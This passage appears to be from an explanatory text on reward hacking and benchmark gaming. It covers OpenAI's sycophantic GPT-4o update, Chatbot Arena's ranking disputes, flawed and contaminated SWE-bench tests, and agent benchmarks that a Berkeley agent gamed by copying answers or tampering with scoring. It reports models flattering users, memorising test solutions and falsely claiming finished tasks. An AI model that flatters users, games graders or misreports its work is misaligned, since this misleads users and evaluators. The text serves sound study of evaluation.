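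All these remedies assume that the score is at least an attempt to measure the goal. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model to answer yes-or-no legal questions using a hand-written score that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length but deliberately ignored whether the answer was right. They applied a KL penalty throughout. The score climbed steadily, while the share of correct answers fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%. Most of the fall came from missing answers. The model had to finish within 256 tokens, and its responses grew to fill that space, which often cut off the line with the answer. It gave a properly formatted answer 11% of the time, down from 90%. On the roughly 35 questions it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, so the training may not have damaged its legal reasoning.

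### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was *sycophantic*: it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

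OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

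Changing how much each signal counts toward the reward can change which answers training favors, even if neither signal becomes less accurate. In an invented example, an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users' clicks, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks count for 10% of the reward, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for half, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

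Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The company also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's guidelines discourage it.

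The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their clicks will also do well in a test that counts those clicks, just as the members of an ensemble can all overrate the same answer. Rankings based on users' votes face the same risk. The testers' unease was the only evidence of trouble that didn't depend on users' feedback. OpenAI overrode it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

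OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The clicks measured whether an answer pleased someone at that moment, but not whether it served that person a month later. This blind spot existed before anyone trained on the clicks, and training then exploited it, so this is also a case of gaming. It is less clear that GPT-4o went over a peak like the ones in the laboratory, because the clicks may have pushed the model in the wrong direction from the start. OpenAI has published neither a curve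 nor a count of sycophantic answers, and it did not report retraining the model without the new signal to isolate its effect.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let volunteers try some new versions before release, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, and it takes longer to collect. OpenAI also committed to treating problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

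## Chatbot Arena, a ranking by users' votes

OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o on clicks from its own users. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects similar judgements from its visitors and uses them to rank models from many companies. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities launched it in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The goal is to find out which models serve people best, and the proxy is how often visitors prefer one model's answer to another's.

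### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Its founders explain in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) that they ask for a comparison instead of a score because it is hard to get so many different people to grade by the same standard.

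Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind reward models, to all the votes at once. On Arena's scale it reads:

probability that visitors prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

If A is rated 1,300 and B 1,200, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is 0.56, and the probability that A wins is 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%. A lead of 10 points gives only 51.4%. Arena fits all the votes together, so it can compare two models that were never paired, as long as pairings with other models connect them. Arena also calculates a margin of error for each rating, and a model ranks below another only if their margins don't overlap.

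People trusted the ranking largely because it seemed hard to cheat. Visitors write their own questions, which makes contamination less likely, and there is no answer key to leak. Voters can't favour a famous brand, and they can ask for things with no single right answer, such as a poem or advice. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements.

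From the start, there were things Arena could not measure. Its rating compares models only with each other, so it would not show that users had become harder to please, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests. Users who don't know the answer to their own question may also vote for a well-written mistake. The site cut prompts off at 12,000 characters, which ruled out long documents. Coverage of subjects was also uneven, and a released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

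### Unreleased models on the site

Those last two details come from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough outside audit of the ranking. Many of its authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began looking into the site in 2024, when one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They assembled records of about 2 million battles (Arena's word for comparisons), covering 243 models from 42 developers.

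Arena left unreleased models out of the data it published. To find them, Singh and colleagues ran a script that visited the site from January to March 2025, collected 5,864 battles and asked the models who they were. In the weeks before Meta released its Llama 4 models, 27 unreleased models on the main ranking identified themselves as Meta's. Another 16 appeared on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main ranking, and academic laboratories had none. The models' answers can be wrong, so these counts are approximate.

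Arena published scores only for publicly available models. A developer could therefore test many versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not tell whether Meta had chosen a model this way.

### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer submits 27 versions that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each is based on a limited number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, according to a University of Washington table. The best of the 27 versions will therefore score about 12.7 points too high on average.

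| Equal versions tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 27 | 22.0 | 12.7 | 6.9 |

An advantage of 12.7 points implies winning only 51.8% of battles against an otherwise equal opponent, but it can change a model's rank because scores are close together. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same image model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models had scores in between.

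Testing many versions is far more useful when they differ in quality, as real versions do. If the true ratings of the 27 have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer will be about 42 points above the average version. By the same calculation as for the programmers' hiring test, about 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck, so the developer has mostly found a version that visitors do prefer. This gives the developer an advantage on Arena over a rival who submits only one model, even if the rival's models are better on average. However, the version that wins the most votes there may not be the most useful one elsewhere. Singh and colleagues also tested two promising versions of a larger image model. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

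### Who receives the questions

Each battle also gives the developers of both models a real user's request, which they can learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, together slightly more than the 38.6% that went to the 124 models combined whose weights anyone can download. Companies collect more data if they have many models on the site or if the site shows their models often. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every request sent to it, while one whose model runs elsewhere could ask Arena for only 20% of the data on its models.

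Some of the requests are also repeats. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o chose between each answer and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

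| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, in which the models learned the peculiarities of Arena without becoming better in general. That is plausible, but a model that has practised on real people's requests may well have become better at answering them without learning new facts, and MMLU could fail to measure that improvement.

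Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating comes from the questions people asked while Arena was showing it, but what people ask changes over time. For instance, Russian prompts grew from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would be underrated. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

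### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply disputing most of these findings. It objects most strongly to the claim that private testing can add 100 points to a score, which came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between versions. Arena is right about this. The summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the larger gain and 27 to produce the smaller one, and nobody outside the companies knows how much their versions differ.

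Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points that the method in the table above gives for 50 equal versions. It adds that the bias shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after release, and that any larger gain must come from a better model. It also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Arena's reply is a fair answer to the charge that high scores are luck, but it assumes that the version with the most votes is the best one.

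Arena points out that the two scores for the model submitted twice had overlapping margins of error, so they gave no evidence of a difference. That is true, but Singh and colleagues' point was that a developer who can discard the lower score gains from chance even when the copies are identical.

Arena also denies favouring large companies or having an "unstated policy". It says its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and anyone may submit as many versions as Arena has capacity to test. Counting image models, it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before their study. Arena also promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that all developers may test several versions, which suggests the existing policy did not make this clear.

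The dispute over data shares is mostly about definitions. Arena objects to the 8.8% figure for open-source models and puts the share of open models at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other models with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%. Arena confirms that it shows the best models more often, and says it does so to give visitors a better experience.

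Arena rejects the 112% gain because a language model, not a person, judged the answers. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human ranking. But that correlation comes from models that weren't trained for this experiment, and it might break down for models trained on Arena data, in the way Goodhart described. The experiment shows that training on Arena data raises a model's score when GPT-4o judges its answers to Arena's questions, but how many human votes the model would win is unknown.

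Besides clarifying its policy, Arena said it would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena also planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions with 2,000 votes each and releases the one with the highest score. That score would be 15.5 points too high on average, and 2,000 new votes would cut the excess to about 7.8 points, assuming old and new votes count equally. Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' first two recommendations, to publish the scores of all tested versions and to limit how many a developer can test.

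### Llama 4

By then Arena had already had to deal with a ranked model that differed from the released one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of the models, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the site, according to the text reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

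Within days, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the released version to the ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also tightened its rules. Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena" (quoted in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a repost of an article by The Verge).

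| | Experimental Maverick | Released Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for | Conversation and human preference | General use |
| Available to download | No | Yes |
| Place on Arena, April 2025 | 2nd | 32nd |

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports the 32nd place and cautions that score differences between models are often marginal. Still, Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version ranked below older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

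This didn't require fake votes. Visitors preferred the experimental model's answers, and its score recorded their votes accurately. But the score misled anyone who took it as a guide to the model they could download. The votes also can't show whether the experimental version was more useful or only more likeable.

### Length, formatting and style control

A month before Llama 4, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that models could overfit to the format and topics popular on Arena. Singh and colleagues' records may include an example of this. When their script asked Meta's unreleased models who they were, most replied with something like "Llama, trained by Meta." One, code-named "spider", called the question "very direct and refreshing", answered it, then wrote several more sentences about its training data and its "teachers" at Meta.

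Visitors tend to prefer answers that are longer or that use headings, bold type and lists. This preference is partly reasonable, since a longer answer may be more complete and a list may be easier to read. But a developer can add length and formatting without improving the content, just as training against a reward model can produce longer answers that are no better.

In 2024 Arena introduced *style control*, which estimates how much these features influence votes and removes that influence from the ratings. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

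probability that visitors prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(rating lead of A + style advantage of A) ÷ 400))

The style advantage depends on differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the difference is the length of A minus the length of B, divided by their combined length. Suppose the program estimates that a difference of 1 is worth 80 points (an invented figure). If A writes 600 words and B writes 200, the difference is 400 ÷ 800, or 0.5, which gives A a style advantage of 40 points. Visitors will then choose A 56% of the time even if the two models are otherwise equally good. The ordinary rating would put A 40 points ahead, but with style control the two would tie.

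The program can separate the effect of style from other influences on votes because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short ones to others. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the program attributes the extra wins to length. This is only a correlation, so when an answer is longer because it covers something the other answer left out, style control removes credit that the model deserved. Style control also corrects only for the features Arena has chosen to count, such as words and headings. These counts don't detect flattery, so a model would keep any votes it gained by complimenting users.

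### Arena as a business

Arena is now a company with a stake in the market it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, including detailed analyses of model performance based on its users' feedback. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, Reuters reported. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June, and attributes this to the paid evaluations. In October investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

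The public can still compare models for free, and Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month. But some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. This gives Arena a reason to keep them happy, although Arena also depends on people believing that the ranking is fair. The paid analyses raise another problem even if Arena treats every company alike. Developers can use detailed information about what voters like to build a better product, but they can also use it just to win more votes.

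Arena has also moved beyond asking which answer people prefer. Visitors can have models write programs and build whole projects, and the company now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks. With the October funding it launched an alignment ranking, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 described in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The ranking covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable were sixth and ninth. A visitor comparing two confident answers could easily miss all three faults, and might even vote for the model that falsely says it finished.

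## SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that was retired

Visitors to Arena can vote for an answer that sounds right but isn't. Code can be checked more strictly, by running it. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses this check to measure how well AI models repair real software. The goal is a repair that the software's developers could use, and the proxy is whether the repair passes the project's automated tests. In August 2024 OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified. It became the standard measure of progress in AI coding, but OpenAI stopped using it eighteen months after its release.

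### One task from start to finish

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites in the Python programming language. Someone filed a bug report because Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django checked each name against a pattern that ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either the end of a text or the position just before a final line break. Django's developers replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, in both places the pattern occurred.

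SWE-bench restores the project to its state before that repair. A model receives the bug report and the project's code and must write a *patch*, a set of edits to the files. It doesn't get the developers' repair or the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests on the patched code. The first set fails on the old code and passes on the developers' version, so for this bug it must include a username that ends in a line break. The second set passes on both versions and checks whether the patch broke anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes. It could make the same edit as the developers or add a separate check for line breaks, since either would make Django reject those usernames.

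### How 500 tasks became the standard

The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own repairs, and some of the tests reject other correct repairs. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that a setting called "copy" has no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The test requires the program to show a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion that the model can't read.

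OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task in which at least one of them found a serious problem. The programmers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% overall. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new tasks were easier on average, and fewer than 10% would take a programmer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the old benchmark had probably understated what models could do.

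By the summer of 2025, the best models scored 70 to 75%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how companies quoted the score in product launches and sales presentations, and how buyers used it to choose tools. Progress then slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI began to ask whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

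### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
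| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests load a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails immediately. In a task from the algebra program SymPy, the developers fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

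The 59.4% applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI's model struggled with, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier been confident that only 5 to 10% were flawed, partly because three people had checked each task. Those checkers evidently missed a lot. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

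If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models were close to that in February 2026, which would explain why progress had slowed. A model could score above that only by guessing the unstated details or by having learned them in training.

### Repairs that models remembered

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included a note that this setting might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2.

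OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the solution to each task and had it question each model for up to 15 rounds to find out what the model had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three tested models could reproduce details of some tasks. When GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of the username task, Gemini reproduced the bug report's content and the edit, including the `\Z`. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from another project's code.

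None of this requires cheating, because the projects' code is public. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that contamination was likely for this reason.

It is harder to say how much contamination raised the scores, because OpenAI gives examples but no count of the contaminated tasks and no estimate of what the models would have scored without them. A model that remembers the username repair might well have found it anyway, since it takes only a tiny edit. A Django programmer would also ordinarily know which settings were added in which version. Memory probably matters most on the faulty tasks, where a model needs details it can't work out from the description. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development, a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

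### Twelve Python projects

Even with fair tests and no contamination, SWE-bench Verified would cover only a small part of programming. All of its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports that Django supplied 850 of the original benchmark's 2,294 tasks, SymPy 386 and scikit-learn 229. Those three projects account for 64% of the total. The repairs are also small. In a sample of 95 tasks from three of the projects, the developers changed about 17 lines of code on average.

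Unlike contamination, this blind spot doesn't make the score itself wrong. A model that scores 80% may really be able to repair 80% of such bugs, but the score is weak evidence of whether it could write a phone app or reorganise a bank's payment system.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Another blind spot concerns the patches themselves. An open-source project has *maintainers*, people who decide which changes to accept, and they also care whether code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. These tasks had taken the human programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's patches passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood. Four of the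 15 had passed the tests, and these had the following faults:

| Fault | Patches, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Too few new tests | 4 |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 3 |
| Formatting errors | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 |
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. So the agent had done useful work, though less than a pass suggests. The estimates are rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards than most.

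For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had originally accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

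The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Most of the others were nearly good enough, so the 68% partly reflects how much such decisions depend on the reviewer. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as graders than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

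The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Some rejected patches only violated the project's style rules, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the reported bug. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

In other ways the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. They had one attempt at each task, while programmers usually revise their work after review, and the human patches were the finished versions. METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But it suggests the gap makes the slowdown in its first trial with developers slightly less surprising.

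METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. When it checked failing patches for 27 tasks, it found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks. The results may differ because METR's sample was small and not random, or because patches that fail an unfair test often have other faults too. If unfair rejections are more common than METR found, the true gap between tests and maintainers is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

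### The successor and its audits

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Pro has longer tasks, and some come from private commercial code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* reports that the best model at launch, GPT-5, solved only 23.3% of the public tasks, while most top models scored over 70% on Verified. OpenAI had also found some contamination in Pro, but much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

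One day after the recommendation, a critic published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, carried out with Claude's help. Many tests hardly checked the requested function. One task asks for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another has tests that only a wrong patch can pass. The developers had confused "is one of" with "is not one of", and the benchmark contains the tests from before they corrected this. A reader who had audited the full set replied that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

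In May the start-up Datacurve compared Pro's grader with a language model's verdicts on 30 tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's grader rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it found error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. The language model could also be wrong, but the result for Pro fits what others found.

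OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of all tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the real share could be higher. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

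By then the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks had all been unsolvable, no model could have scored much above 70%. But some were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete work, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also have guessed or remembered details the tasks left out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's history.

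### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Jatin Ganhotra's article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did to limit contamination, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should report a separate score for that part.

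To illustrate what the second score would add, suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the audit has identified 82 tasks as faulty.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks solved, out of 82 | 20 | 60 |
| Sound tasks solved, out of 418 | 380 | 340 |
| Score on all tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Score on sound tasks | 91% | 81% |

Model A is clearly better at the sound tasks, and Model B's success on the faulty ones suggests that it had seen the answers, but the usual score doesn't show either of these things.

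Outsiders can't do this calculation with OpenAI's two 2026 audits. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, although it had released all of its reviewers' ratings in 2024. AI companies have begun to mention signs of memorisation in footnotes while still reporting the scores.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on a private coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but didn't describe the tasks. An audit trail would help, but readers would still have to trust the company that wrote it. For public benchmarks, a list of the unstated details that tests require would be useful to readers, but it could also end up in the training data of the next models.

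The trail would also need to describe the software that runs the model, because this can greatly change a score. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on an easier selection of SWE-bench tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software around it. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes similar discrepancies in the announcements of September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model.

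### Real gains behind the flawed scores

Despite these faults, the rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified reflected a large improvement in coding ability. Unfair tests hold scores down, so they can't explain the rise from 33% to 81%. Contamination could explain some of it, but results from other graders and new tasks also provide evidence of progress.

METR estimated the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that each model could complete half the time. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length rose from 4 minutes to 50 when automated tests graded the work, and from 2 minutes to 8 when maintainers did. The tests greatly overstated the models' ability, but the maintainers' grades also showed improvement. METR warns that the data are too noisy to compare the two rates of progress.

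DeepSWE helps check for contamination. Epoch AI describes it as 113 new tasks in 91 projects and five programming languages. Datacurve's staff wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The graders check what the program does instead of how the model wrote it. In the launch announcements that Marie collected, four models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 67% and 75%. Their set-ups differed, so their ranking means little, but memorised fixes can't account for scores that high.

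Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to measure whether patches are good enough to accept. Its benchmark uses criteria that open-source maintainers wrote, and a patch that fails an essential criterion gets zero points. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a version with larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
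|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

These percentages are averages of points, not shares of acceptable patches, so they can't be compared directly with METR's results. They do suggest that current models often meet the essential criteria. If those criteria had included documentation and new tests, none of the 15 patches in METR's 2025 review would have met them. The benchmark's difficulty also affects how the models compare. The six models were within 8 points of each other on the older version but are up to 22 points apart on the newer one, where SWE-2 drops from third place to last.

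## AI agents that pass the test without doing the task

SWE-bench's faults were in its tasks and tests. On many newer benchmarks, the model being tested can also interfere with the grading. These *agent benchmarks* let a model open files, run programs or browse the web, and then check whether it completed the task. The goal is a model that can do such work, and the proxy is the share of tasks the grader marks as passed.

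*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how an agent works. The model reads the task and outputs a request for an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model requests no further action. The grader then inspects what the agent left behind, for instance by running tests on its code. By then the agent may have been working on the same computer for hours. If it can access the tests, the answers or the scoring program, it can raise its score without doing the task, for instance by copying the answers or changing how it is scored.

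### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that they had built an agent to exploit such weaknesses in eight widely used agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% or very close to it on six of them without solving a single task. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which sets tasks on a desktop computer.

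The team's general diagnosis is that the benchmarks did not isolate the agent from the system that graded it. Hao Wang, the doctoral student who led the work, told Buntz that traditional software development had an explicit design stage, which is ignored in many agent benchmarks.

The Berkeley agent was built to cheat, so its scores show only how much cheating the benchmarks allowed. A ranked model could have topped any of the eight lists entirely by doing the tasks. Somebody has to read the records of its runs to find out whether it did.

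An agent can also get undeserved points without gaming the test. The post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a separate audit that found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In a talk of the same title, Kang (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing outperforms OpenAI's o3-mini on one of the ten, TAU-bench. TAU-bench simulates customer service and compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that does nothing passes whenever the database should stay unchanged.

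### How often models cheat

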